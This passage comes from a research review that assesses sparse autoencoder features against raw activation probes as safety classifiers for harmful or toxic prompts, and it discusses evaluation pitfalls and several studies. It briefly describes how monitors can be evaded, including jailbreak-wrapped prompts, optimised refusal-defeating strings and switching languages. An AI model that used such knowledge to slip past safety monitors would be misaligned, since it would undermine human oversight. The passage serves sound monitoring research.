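Every method needs the same training examples, labels and test cases, and related cases have to stay on the same side of the train-test split. Tsatsos kept each type of safe prompt together with its unsafe counterparts, so no classifier could train on one and be tested on the other.

Some layers of a language model produce activations that are more useful for a task than others. Researchers can use the same layer for every method or choose the best layer for each method using data outside the test set. Choosing separately is usually fairer, because a classifier limited to 16 SAE features may perform badly at a layer where no single feature represents the concept, while a probe on the raw activations can still combine thousands of weak signals.

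Each token in a text has its own activations, and pooling combines them into one representation of the whole text. A method that uses every token's activations has an advantage over one that uses only the last token's, regardless of the kind of features either method uses.

If researchers try 50 settings for their own method but run the baseline once with default settings, part of any lead their method has comes from the extra tuning.

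Comparing methods on F1 or recall is fair only if every method's threshold is set by the same rule, such as flagging at most 1% of harmless validation messages. The thresholds also have to suit the data being tested. When Tsatsos set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of toxic OR-Bench prompts at those thresholds.

#### How choosing on test data creates a false win

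All of these choices should use validation data, because the best of many results on test data is partly luck. Suppose a raw probe and 20 versions of an SAE classifier would each catch 80% of harmful messages in the long run at the same false positive rate. On a test set with 100 harmful messages, the measured recall of each one has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.04. If the errors of the 20 versions are independent, the highest measured recall among them will average about 0.87. A paper that compares this result with the raw probe's 0.80 would report a gain of seven points that is due entirely to chance.

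Twenty versions is not many, since three SAE sizes, three levels of sparsity and three numbers of selected features already make 27. The false gain from choosing the best version on the test set is usually smaller than it would be if the versions' errors were independent, because versions built on the same language model share many errors. A paired bootstrap on the winning version would not remove this gain, because it doesn't account for the versions that lost. If the researchers choose the version on validation data and run only that one on the test set, its expected recall is 0.80, which is the correct value.

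### Do SAEs improve a practitioner's choice of probe?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) designed a large experiment around these conditions. They collected 113 data sets with yes/no labels, such as whether a headline was on the front page or whether a message is spam. Only a few concern harm, including toxicity, hate speech and offensive language. The main experiments used activations from the language model Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text, along with SAEs already published for that model.

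The researchers trained five kinds of baseline on the raw activations:

- logistic regression;
- logistic regression after principal component analysis, which compresses the activations into fewer numbers;
- k-nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples;
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees;
- a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network.

The researchers chose from ten settings for each method. For the SAE probes, they calculated each feature's average value on positive and on negative training examples, kept the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most, and trained a logistic regression on those. They used AUROC throughout, so the scores didn't depend on a classification threshold.

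#### The "quiver of arrows" test

The researchers imagined a practitioner who has a set of methods, the "quiver", and uses whichever does best on validation data. They measured how much the selected method's test AUROC changed when they added the SAE probes to the quiver, instead of only checking which method scored highest.

Giving a practitioner more probes to choose from can lower test performance. Suppose the best raw probe has an AUROC of 0.90 on both validation and test data, and an SAE probe has 0.91 on validation data but 0.88 on test data. A practitioner who chooses by validation AUROC will switch to the SAE probe, and test AUROC will fall by 0.02.

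Under standard conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner would have selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 data sets. Average test AUROC fell slightly, and the entire drop came from those 14 data sets because the selected method stayed the same on the other 99.

This design could be a little unfair to SAEs, since each additional SAE probe is another chance for a lucky validation score. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this, but when they compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, the SAE probe also did worse. They used layer 20 because the baselines worked best there, which favours the baselines, but they chose the SAEs and the number of features partly from test results, which favours the SAEs. They consider this leak of test data slight because they relied on trends across many data sets.

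On average, SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement when training data was scarce or mislabelled, conditions where a raw probe has trouble learning and SAEs might have helped. The researchers tried training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples, and training labels of which up to half were wrong. With very few examples, several methods often had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke these ties in favour of SAEs, so the frequent selection of SAE probes there doesn't show that they were better. Experiments on a second language model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave similar results overall.

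SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French translations. Users could easily evade a safety classifier with this weakness by switching languages.

#### The imbalance experiment

The experiment most relevant to safety varied the share of positives from 5% to 95% in 19 steps, with the same share in the training and test sets. Practitioners would have selected SAE probes more often at the extremes, but the average gain was again about zero.

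This is good evidence for moderately rare classes such as toxic comments, which make up about 8% of some collections, but much weaker evidence for severe misuse. A positive share of 5% is five times that of the running example and 100 times the share of ChatGPT messages that show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent (0.05%). At 0.05%, the average test set of 1,945 examples would contain about one positive, so these data sets were too small for a test at that level.

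The use of AUROC is another limitation. AUROC does not depend on the share of positives in the test set, so the experiment mainly measured the effect of training on unbalanced data. It also does not show whether SAEs improve recall at the very low false positive rates that some operators need.

#### How a better baseline removed most of an advantage

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed raw probes at detecting bioweapons-related text. The researchers used all tokens, not only the last, and represented each text by the highest value each SAE feature reached in it. For the raw baseline, they did the same with each activation dimension. Kantamneni and colleagues consider this baseline weak because a single raw activation dimension is rarely meaningful on its own, so its maximum provides little information.

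They repeated the comparison with a baseline suited to raw activations, an attention-based probe. It gives each token a weight and calculates a weighted average of the tokens' scores:

score = Σ wₜ (xₜ · v), where wₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σ exp(xₛ · q)

Here xₜ stands for the activations at token t, and the second sum runs over all tokens s. The probe learns q, a list of numbers that determines which tokens count most, and v, a list that determines how strongly each token suggests a positive. If only one phrase in a long message is harmful, the probe can put nearly all the weight on that phrase.

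| Comparison | SAE probes win |
|---|---|
| SAE on last token, raw probe on last token | 2.2% of data sets |
| SAE on all tokens, raw probe on last token | 19.6% |
| Both may use all tokens or only the last | 8.7% |

Most of the SAEs' apparent advantage came from reading more tokens. On the hate speech data set, the best SAE version had an AUROC of 0.788, compared with 0.722 for a raw probe on the last token, but the attention-based probe had 0.812.

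The percentages are based on few cases. The paper describes a random selection of 60 data sets, but the three percentages fit only 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The drop from nine wins to four is in the expected direction, but its exact size is uncertain. Other positive results for SAEs have the same weakness, including those of Gallifant and colleagues, whose baseline probes read a single token.

### Random labels and random features

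A probe trained on raw activations can show that an SAE is unnecessary. To find out whether the learned features matter, researchers need to test the same method with the learning removed. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the best-known early form of this idea, using randomised labels.

Researchers at the time trained probes to predict whether a word was a noun, a verb or some other part of speech from a language model's activations. High accuracy seemed to show that the model represented grammar. But a powerful probe might simply memorise the usual tag for each word. Hewitt and Liang therefore gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, kept it the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same probe on these tags. Since the tags have nothing to do with grammar, the probe can only memorise them. The difference between the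 two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference (or selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network had accuracies of 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The neural network is slightly better if judged only by accuracy on the real tags, but its result is much weaker evidence about the language model.

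*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because they do not resemble language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, so the best possible classifier for that task is a pure memoriser. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe had an accuracy of 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This would make it the least selective probe in the study, but a different test in the same paper suggested the opposite. A high control score need not mean that a probe is too powerful, because the activations contain the identity of each word, which is all a probe needs to look up a random tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which takes into account the effort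 of learning as well as the final accuracy.

#### Control tasks for whole messages

Control tasks need some adaptation for safety classifiers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. Hewitt and Liang's version works because the same words appear in both training and test data. If every input is a different message, however, nothing a probe learns from the random labels carries over to new messages, so any probe would score at chance on the control test set and look perfectly selective.

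The random label must therefore be assigned to something that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives an example. Its probes predicted whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning would help the model when inserted elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could have scored well just by recognising the position. In one control, the researchers gave each position a random label. In another, they shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes had a higher AUROC than the shuffled-label probes in all 50 main cases, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

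A safety team could do the same with attack templates. If all harmful test prompts come from 20 known templates and all harmless ones from 20 public sources, the team can give each template and source a random label. A probe that predicts these labels well on new prompts can recognise where a prompt comes from, and its success on the real labels may depend on this ability.

#### SAEs with frozen random parts

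Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the method instead of the labels. An SAE has an encoder, which calculates how active each feature is, and a decoder, which rebuilds the original activations by adding up one direction per active feature. The researchers trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted kinds on the same data:

- **Frozen decoder:** each feature's direction is random and stays fixed, while the encoder learns normally.
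- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move only a limited distance (to a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the starting point).
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights are random and fixed, so training changes only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

One of their tests was sparse probing. For each concept, such as a profession or a programming language, they selected the single most informative feature and measured how accurately it predicted the label. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. In the main experiments, the restricted SAEs came within 0.001 to 0.07 of the fully trained ones. The headline averages are 0.69 for the restricted SAEs and 0.72 for the fully trained ones, so the restricted SAEs achieved about 86% of the improvement over guessing.

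Random SAEs can score well partly because each of these SAEs had at least 73,728 features. With that many to choose from, researchers will find some that match almost any concept by chance. A high sparse-probing score is therefore poor evidence that training discovered meaningful features, and the gap between the trained and the random SAE is the figure to report.

That gap is not always small. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test with three random seeds, two language models and several layers, and the trained SAEs were significantly better than the restricted versions in 21 of 30 comparisons. One of the 21 was against a restricted SAE that had failed completely and scored exactly 0.50. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, one trained SAE had an accuracy of 0.813, compared with 0.736 for its best restricted version.

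The frozen encoder is the most direct random baseline for a claim about classification, because a probe uses only the encoder's output and the encoder can still learn in both frozen-decoder versions. In the three-seed results, trained SAEs beat the better of two frozen-encoder versions by 0.05 to 0.12, a larger margin than the headline suggests. None of the concepts concerned harm, so a safety study would need to train its own random SAEs and measure the gap on its own task.

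#### How large a difference has to be

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined the tests that researchers use to compare sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by running each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. For sparse probing with one feature, a difference between two single runs was reliable only if it was at least 0.035. Many of the gaps in Korznikov and colleagues' main plots, which use one seed, are smaller than that, so they don't establish whether the trained SAE is better than the baseline or equal to it.

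A version of sparse probing based on 113 data sets from Kantamneni and colleagues needed a difference of only 0.004. The standard version uses five data sets, so chance effects in any one of them influence the result more. Chanin found the larger version the most reliable test overall, though it still separated SAEs of similar design poorly.

Two other tests, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, were much worse. Both measure how a classifier changes when researchers switch off selected SAE features. In some common settings, scores on both fell as the SAE received more training. Chanin also built artificial data with known true features, and one setting of Spurious Correlation Removal ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. Results from these two tests alone are weak evidence that an SAE is good.

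#### Training the SAE again

If a safety argument depends on particular features, it is useful to check whether they reappear in a second training run. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs several times from different random starting points and ranked the features by how much worse the language model predicted text without them. In the older model GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in another run. In the two Gemma 2 models, 87% and 92% of the top 50 had a close match.

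The researchers traced the problem to a few extremely large activation values, which each run reconstructs with a different set of features. When they trained the SAE without the dominant direction these values produce, the share of top features with a match in another run rose to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. A feature that doesn't recur can still be part of an accurate classifier, but a team that tells auditors "this feature detects requests for weapons" should check that a second SAE also has such a feature.

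### May a study leave out fine-tuned models?

Studies of interpretable classifiers sometimes omit fine-tuned language models on the grounds that nobody can inspect how they reach their verdicts. This is reasonable when the claim is about features. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, asked whether SAEs improve on raw activations, and a fine-tuned model's score would not have answered that. An investigator who wants to know why a monitor fails may also get more from a list of features than from a slightly more accurate verdict.

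The argument is much weaker when a paper recommends a classifier for use. People harmed by a missed message gain nothing from the classifier's readable features. If a fine-tuned model catches 90 of 100 harmful messages and an SAE classifier catches 80 at the same false positive rate, using the SAE classifier means missing ten more harmful messages. An operator may accept that, for example because a regulator demands explanations, but can only make an informed choice if the paper reports both numbers.

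An interpretability method's benefit also needs evidence, because readable descriptions are easy to produce and can be wrong. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, a language model's descriptions of features predicted their activity with an accuracy of 0.90 for a trained SAE and 0.88 for one whose directions had stayed close to random. In Kantamneni and colleagues' study, one feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

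SAE features did help those researchers find faults in their data. When they were classifying text as AI-written or human, one useful feature responded mainly to punctuation, which led them to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They later found the same difference by running an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens and looking at where it responded most strongly. The SAE wasn't necessary, but it was more convenient because tools for browsing its features already existed.

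A fair test of interpretability would measure whether the method helps people find problems such as misleading clues in the training data. Researchers could plant one such clue, give one group the SAE features and another the raw probe with its highest-scoring texts, and record how many people in each group find the clue within an hour.

### Is a linear probe an interpretability method?

Whether interpretability can justify choosing an SAE over a raw probe depends partly on how interpretable the probe is. Probing has historically been part of interpretability. Kramár and colleagues describe it as a technique for diagnosing what information a model's internal states contain, which researchers later adapted into safety monitors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also covers probes as part of the field. A linear probe is a single direction in activation space, and anyone can list the texts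 that score highest along it.

However, a probe's thousands of weights have no individual meaning, and it learns only what separates its labeled classes. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information, not that the model uses it. A probe may also detect something other than what its name suggests, as when Tsatsos's probes flagged benign prompts that sounded dangerous. An SAE can break a classification down into several features, which Kantamneni and colleagues see as a theoretical advantage. If a probe relies on both violent language and a jailbreak template, its highest-scoring texts may reveal only the stronger clue, while an SAE could show the two separately.

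A linear probe is an interpretability method for testing whether information is present in a model, but a poor one for explaining what a verdict is based on. Researchers who only want to know whether the information is present can't dismiss a raw probe as uninterpretable when it matches the SAE. If they want to explain the verdicts, they can prefer the SAE despite its lower AUROC, provided that its features, tested one at a time, do explain them.

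## Reading the evidence on sparse autoencoder features for safety tasks

Since early 2025, five teams have built safety classifiers on the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and their results seem to contradict each other. Three teams report that the features work well, one found them worse than an ordinary probe on the raw activations, and one found that whether they work well depends on how much data and computation an operator has. Much of the conflict comes from differences in which tokens the classifiers use and which baselines they were compared against.

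### Toxic comments, jailbreaks and bank queries

Gallifant and colleagues report that sparse autoencoder features achieve a macro F1 above 0.8 in "safety-critical classification tasks", higher than both word counts (TF-IDF) and probes on the model's raw activations (hidden states). Their paper lists 12 data sets. Five are for yes/no classification of text: whether a comment is toxic, a question concerns elections, an instruction is unsafe, a prompt is a jailbreak attempt, or a model's answer is correct. Four others contain text labelled with 3 to 77 classes, such as the subjects of bank customers' queries, and the last three contain pictures, including some of flowers and Indian dishes.

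It is unclear which tasks the headline score covers. The researchers say they focused on three yes/no tasks (jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxicity). But they explain in a footnote that they left one baseline out of the main comparison because it only works with two classes, so some tasks in that comparison must have had more. A macro F1 of 0.8 means something very different with 77 classes than with two, and an average over both kinds of task is hard to interpret.

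The activations come from three of Google's Gemma 2 models: one with 2 billion parameters, one with 9 billion, and a version of the larger one trained to follow instructions. The researchers trained no SAEs themselves. They used a collection that Google had already published, Gemma Scope, at an early, a middle and a late layer of each model. Their default method has five steps:

1. Run the text through the model and record the activations of every token at one layer.
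2. Pass each token's activations through the SAE, which leaves about 100 features active per token.
3. Add up each feature's values over all tokens.
4. Binarise the sums: replace each one with 1 if it is greater than 1, and with 0 otherwise.
5. Train a logistic regression on these ones and zeros, and test it with five-fold cross-validation.

The list from step 4 records which features were clearly present somewhere in the text, much like a word count with concepts in place of words. Step 3 adds up values over the whole text, so a faintly active feature can still pass the limit if the text is long, and the text's length can therefore affect the verdict.

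The researchers also tried keeping only the 20 or 50 strongest features of each token, and skipping step 4. Some of these versions did slightly better on some tasks, but the researchers preferred the default because it needs less computation. Middle layers usually scored a little higher than early or late ones. Wider SAEs, which have more features, scored lower on average.

### Macro F1 on a balanced test set

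The paper's table of data sets gives the number of classes in each one but not how many examples belong to each class, and the paper gives no reason for choosing macro F1. The usual reason is class imbalance. For the multilingual toxicity data, which fill the largest part of the study, that reason does not apply. The data come from TextDetox, a 2024 competition on rewriting toxic text, and its data card lists 2,500 toxic and 2,500 non-toxic texts for each language. (The paper's text names French as one of its five languages, but its results are for German, which is also the one on the card.)

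Macro F1 is an acceptable metric on balanced data. A classifier that catches 90% of toxic texts and flags 30% of harmless ones has a macro F1 of 0.798 and an accuracy of 0.80, so either metric would do. But a reader may take a high macro F1 as evidence that the classifier works when harmful texts are rare, which a balanced test doesn't measure.

For English texts, F1 could exceed 0.99, but the paper's table of results by language gives 0.969. If the errors are split evenly, the classifier catches 96.9% of toxic texts and flags 3.1% of harmless ones, so it is slightly better than classifier B in the running example. At a prevalence of 1%, its precision would be 0.24. Most of the English texts come from the Jigsaw comments. Roughly one in ten comments in the original Jigsaw collection is toxic, so the share of toxic texts in the test is about five times too high even for that source.

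Which kind of F1 was reported matters more for the weaker results. When the researchers trained on English and tested on Chinese, F1 was only 0.592, and the table does not show whether this is macro F1 or the F1 of the toxic class. If it is macro F1, the classifier did somewhat better than a coin toss, which scores 0.50. If it is the F1 of the toxic class, the classifier did worse than flagging every example as toxic, which scores 0.67.

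Class shares would be most useful for another of the paper's experiments, in which the classifier predicts whether the instruction-tuned 9B model will answer a factual question correctly. Macro F1 was above 80% when the prompt contained a correct passage about the subject, and about 20% lower when the passage was missing or wrong. But the model presumably answers more questions correctly with the correct passage, so the share of positives changes with the prompt. Because macro F1 depends on that share, this change alone could explain some of the drop.

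The researchers also found that features from the 2B model predicted the larger model's correctness nearly as well as the larger model's own features, and sometimes better. They see this as promising for using small models to oversee larger ones. A simpler explanation is that both sets of features reflect how difficult the question is. That would still be useful to an operator, but it would provide no information about the larger model's internal state.

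### Every token against the last one

The SAE classifier reads features from the whole text, while the main baseline, a probe on hidden states, reads only the last token's activations. If a comment opens with an insult and ends politely, the SAE classifier has the features of the insult, but the probe depends on whatever information the model has carried forward to the last token. Gallifant and colleagues justify this choice by noting that earlier studies also probed the last token. In their own tests, Kantamneni and colleagues found that letting a raw probe read every token removed much of the apparent advantage of SAEs.

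Even with this head start, the SAE features are barely ahead in the paper's most direct comparison, which gives macro F1 on the multilingual toxicity data at the same layers for both methods:

| Model and test texts | Layer | SAE features | Hidden states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, original language | 9 | 0.759 | 0.772 | −0.013 |
| | 20 | 0.794 | 0.792 | +0.002 |
| | 31 | 0.766 | 0.765 | +0.001 |
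| 9B, translated into English | 9 | 0.763 | 0.771 | −0.008 |
| | 20 | 0.798 | 0.794 | +0.004 |
| | 31 | 0.771 | 0.766 | +0.005 |
| 9B instruction-tuned, original language | 9 | 0.754 | 0.755 | −0.001 |
| | 20 | 0.784 | 0.770 | +0.014 |
| | 31 | 0.751 | 0.755 | −0.004 |
| 9B instruction-tuned, translated into English | 9 | 0.761 | 0.761 | 0 |
| | 20 | 0.778 | 0.776 | +0.002 |
| | 31 | 0.753 | 0.747 | +0.006 |

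SAE features score higher in seven of the 12 comparisons, lower in four and the same in one. Their largest lead is 0.014 and their average lead is 0.0007. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these scores. On 5,000 texts in one language, a score of 0.79 has a standard error of about 0.006, and eight of the 12 differences are smaller than that. Averaging over several languages or using a paired comparison would be more precise. The table supports the claim that the two methods are about equally good, which is a respectable result for features that nobody designed for the task.

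Other results in the paper are more favourable to SAE features. When the researchers varied the amount of training data, the binarised SAE features had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for hidden states. They also report that SAE features reached the highest individual scores across languages and layers, but that a short list of features, chosen by how much their averages differed between toxic and clean texts, had a higher mean score and varied less. The mean is the better guide because an operator can't deploy the best of many results.

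The main chart, which averages over tasks, favours the hidden-state baseline in one respect, because it uses the best hidden-state score for each task across all three models. But the SAE method had far more versions to choose from, with 36 per model (three layers, two SAE widths, three ways of selecting features, and binarising or not). The researchers chose their default after seeing how these versions scored.

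The paper deliberately excludes fine-tuned language models because they "operate under a different, less-interpretable paradigm" and fall outside what it calls zero-shot evaluation. The second reason is odd, since "zero-shot" normally means without labelled examples and the logistic regression learns from thousands of them. Only the SAE wasn't trained on the task. The first reason makes sense for a study of features, but it doesn't justify the exclusion when the abstract also claims that the findings enable "scalable, transparent deployment".

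### Harmful intent behind unfamiliar jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They expected SAEs to do well at recognising harmful requests under distribution shift, when the test data differ in kind from the training data, and chose that task for this reason. A raw probe uses every activation value and can rely on accidental correlations in the training data. They reasoned that a classifier limited to a few meaningful features would have less opportunity to do so.

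The training data combined harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark with harmless instructions from the Alpaca data set, and both were made harder to classify. Harmful requests were wrapped in four jailbreaks, including role-play prompts and a string of characters optimised to defeat refusals. Harmful-looking text was turned into harmless requests, for example by asking only how many words it contained. The shifted test set used other sources, two new jailbreaks and two new harmless disguises, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capitals. The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set 1,014 and the shifted test set 3,850.

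A linear probe on the raw activations of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 in training and validation and 0.999 on the shifted set. The best single SAE feature did worse and could not fit the training data. Classifiers with several features, up to 50, were nearly perfect on familiar data but dropped further than the raw probe on the shifted set, though the team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed about half the gap.

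Unequal pooling does not explain this result. Taking each feature's maximum over all tokens gave the researchers only a small advantage over reading one fixed position near the end of the user's message. They think the model gathers information about harmful content at the token that marks the end of the user's turn, which would leave little to gain from reading other tokens.

The raw probe scored 0.999, which left an SAE classifier almost no room to improve on it. The test still had some value, because Smith and colleagues would have counted a near tie as encouraging, but a harder task would have been fairer to SAEs. AUROC also doesn't show whether a threshold set on familiar jailbreaks would have worked on new ones.

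The comparison favoured the raw probe in another way. While inspecting SAE features, the team noticed that one of the best at separating the two classes responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes, so the raw probe benefited from a dataset fix that the SAE had helped them identify. They add that other methods could probably have found the problem too.

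### Whether sparse probing tests what SAEs are for

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the post's sparse probing experiment does not test whether an SAE breaks activations down into clear and complete concepts. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse classifiers that generalise much better than dense ones. He thought the experiment instead tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. If they do not, he argued, the result counts against interpretability in general as an aid to classification, and he saw no strong reason to have expected it to help.

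Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, replied to Marks that his view of SAEs rested on more than this experiment. He said that attempts at other tasks had failed, that SAEs missed concepts or represented them badly, and that the few successes seemed contrived or limited to discovery. He argued that if people want to justify SAEs by their usefulness, SAEs should be useful for tasks that matter, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted a result slightly below the raw probe's, but he took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

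Marks is right that a poor score for a few features could come from either the sparsity or the SAE itself. In the post, Smith and colleagues separate the two by also training ordinary dense probes, with no limit on the number of features, on the SAE's reconstruction, the version of the activations that the SAE rebuilds from its features. On familiar test data, these probes scored about 0.002 lower in AUROC than a probe on the original activations. On the shifted set, they scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with the SAE trained further on chat data.

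At an AUROC of about 0.95, the probe puts a random harmful and a random harmless prompt in the wrong order about once in 20 times, compared with once in 1,000 at 0.999. The SAE had evidently discarded information that hardly mattered on familiar prompts but mattered a good deal on new ones. Marks accepts that poor reconstruction counts against SAEs specifically.

He also proposed a test he would consider fair, in which people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may use. If the training data contain a misleading clue and nobody can collect examples without it, a person could read the feature descriptions and switch off the features that respond to the clue. Marks and others had done this with a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. He concedes that deleting gendered words later worked well on the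 same task, which makes the success less impressive. None of the five studies compares SAEs with raw probes in this way.

### OpenAI's comparison with prompted probes

Tillman and Mossing (2025) used activations from GPT-4o in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* and reached a more favourable verdict on SAEs. They published the test set class counts for all four of their tasks: harassment (149 positive, 373 negative), violence (222 and 300), wrong answers to factual questions (1,013 and 1,017) and the sentiment of film reviews (871 and 835). They measured performance with AUROC, so the different class shares do not distort the comparison, though an AUROC of 0.95 on the harassment set would have a standard error of roughly 0.01.

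The SAE had 512,000 features. For each text, the researchers took each feature's maximum activation across all tokens, kept the 1,000 features that best separated the training classes, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this classifier with a probe on the last token's raw activations, a prompted probe, and GPT-4o's direct answers. For the prompted probe, they added an instruction to say, for example, whether the passage contained violence.

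The prompted probe needed the fewest labelled examples to do well. With plenty of examples, the SAE classifier roughly matched it, and both could beat GPT-4o's own answers. The SAE classifier also usually beat the raw probe. Tillman and Mossing therefore recommend prompted probes where running the model again on each text is practical, and SAE classifiers where it isn't.

That last comparison is again between a method that uses all tokens and one that uses only the last. The researchers tried taking the maximum of each raw activation over all tokens, but this made the raw probe worse, as Kantamneni and colleagues had also found. Averaging over all tokens was also worse than reading only the last one. But both are poor ways to pool raw activations, and the study did not include an attention-based probe.

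The results on film reviews show how much pooling matters. With few training examples, the SAE classifier did worse than the last-token probe. It was competitive again when the researchers passed only the last token through the SAE encoder and left out the step that sets most features to zero. They conclude that the last token already holds most of the sentiment and that the other tokens add noise. Prompting may work for a related reason. Adding a question about violence may lead the model to gather information about violence at the final token, which the probe reads. Combining the SAE with prompting brought no substantial further gain, as one would expect if both mainly collect information scattered over the text.

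The SAE classifier was less reliable under distribution shift. The researchers tested how well training on English texts carried over to other languages, and training on single messages to conversations, for both harassment and violence. The SAE classifier generalised worse than the raw probe in two of these four cases, most clearly across languages. The prompted probe generalised at least as well as the raw probe in all four.

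Tillman and Mossing did not test fine-tuned models, the baseline that matters most to an operator with plenty of labelled data. They report anecdotally that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a different and larger data set, matches or slightly beats their best methods on the moderation tasks. They also think their scores understate how well GPT-4o does when asked directly, because they put little work into the prompts and did not let the model reason before answering.

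### Personal data in customers' messages

The best evidence for SAE features comes from *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. Missing any of these could expose a customer's data, so recall was the priority. For privacy reasons, the classifiers had to learn from synthetic messages written by a language model and then work on real ones in English and Japanese.

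The researchers monitored activations from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model running alongside the main one, using an SAE with 32,768 features. Each classifier labelled every token separately, and the researchers counted how many whole items, such as a complete address, it found. An exact match had to begin and end at the right tokens, while a partial match had to cover at least half of the item.

SAE classifiers had higher recall than probes on the raw activations, and the gap was widest on real messages. They also beat attention-based probes, which Goodfire had tuned extensively. The SAE classifiers and the ordinary raw probes both classified each token using only that token's activations, so pooling cannot explain the SAE classifiers' lead over those probes.

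The type of classifier may explain part of the difference. Goodfire tried logistic regression and two methods built from decision trees, and the tree-based methods did best on both kinds of input. Each split in a decision tree uses one number. That suits SAE features, which often mean something individually, better than raw activation values, which rarely do. But the attention-based probes don't have this limitation and still generalised less well, so the type of classifier can't be the whole explanation.

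Recall is also hard to interpret without the false positive rate. Goodfire compares recall at each method's own setting, not at a common false positive rate, though it gives F1 scores in an appendix. It does not report how common personal data are in the test messages.

This is the only one of the five studies to include a fine-tuned language model as a full baseline. That model, a version of DeBERTa considerably smaller than Llama, equalled the SAE classifier's recall on exact matches and had higher recall on partial ones. Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings, but argues that probes are easier to extend because an operator who already runs the model being probed can add a probe for another kind of data without affecting the existing ones. This is also a good argument for probes on raw activations.

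Two of Goodfire's other comparisons are also about probing in general. The SAE classifier had an F1 of 96%, while the same Llama model, prompted to find personal data, had 51%. Prompted models with comparable performance cost from 10 times (GPT-5 Mini) to 500 times (Claude Opus 4.1) as much as the classifier. Goodfire points out that the cost saving applies equally to raw probes.

### A toxicity rule without training

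The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) introduces a collection of SAEs for the Qwen language models and uses them for a much simpler toxicity classifier. For each feature, the researchers calculate

Δ = share of toxic texts in which the feature is active − share of clean texts in which it is active

and keep the one, two, five or ten features with the highest values. The rule then flags a text if any of these features is active at any token. It learns no weights, and anyone can trace a flag to a feature and a word.

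The data are an extended version of the TextDetox collection that covers 13 languages. For each language, the researchers used 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts to choose features, and 500 of each for testing. In English, the best version had an F1 above 0.90 with both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. A tenth of the selection data preserved about 99% of the performance, averaged over the languages.

"Best" here means the layer with the highest F1 on the test texts, out of 28 or 36 layers, so the figure is a little too high. The excess is probably small, because the researchers describe a way to choose a layer from the selection data alone, and it usually picked the best layer or one very close to it.

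More seriously, the toxicity section doesn't compare the rule with any other classifier. *Qwen-Scope* presents the small amount of data needed as a reason to use SAE features instead of training a classifier, but a raw probe trained on the same 400 texts might do as well or better. Gallifant and colleagues' trained classifier had an F1 of 0.969 on English texts from the same competition. The comparison is rough because the language models and test texts differ, but it suggests that the rule's simplicity makes it somewhat less accurate.

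An F1 of 0.90 on balanced data could mean a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. At a prevalence of 1%, only one flag in 12 would then be correct. Because any single feature can trigger a flag, each added feature can only increase the number of false alarms, and longer texts give each feature more chances to trigger one. The researchers count any activity above zero as a flag. An operator could raise that threshold to reduce false alarms, but they do not report how much this would lower recall.

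### Where the five studies conflict

| Study | Metric | Positives in the test data | Baselines | Result for SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
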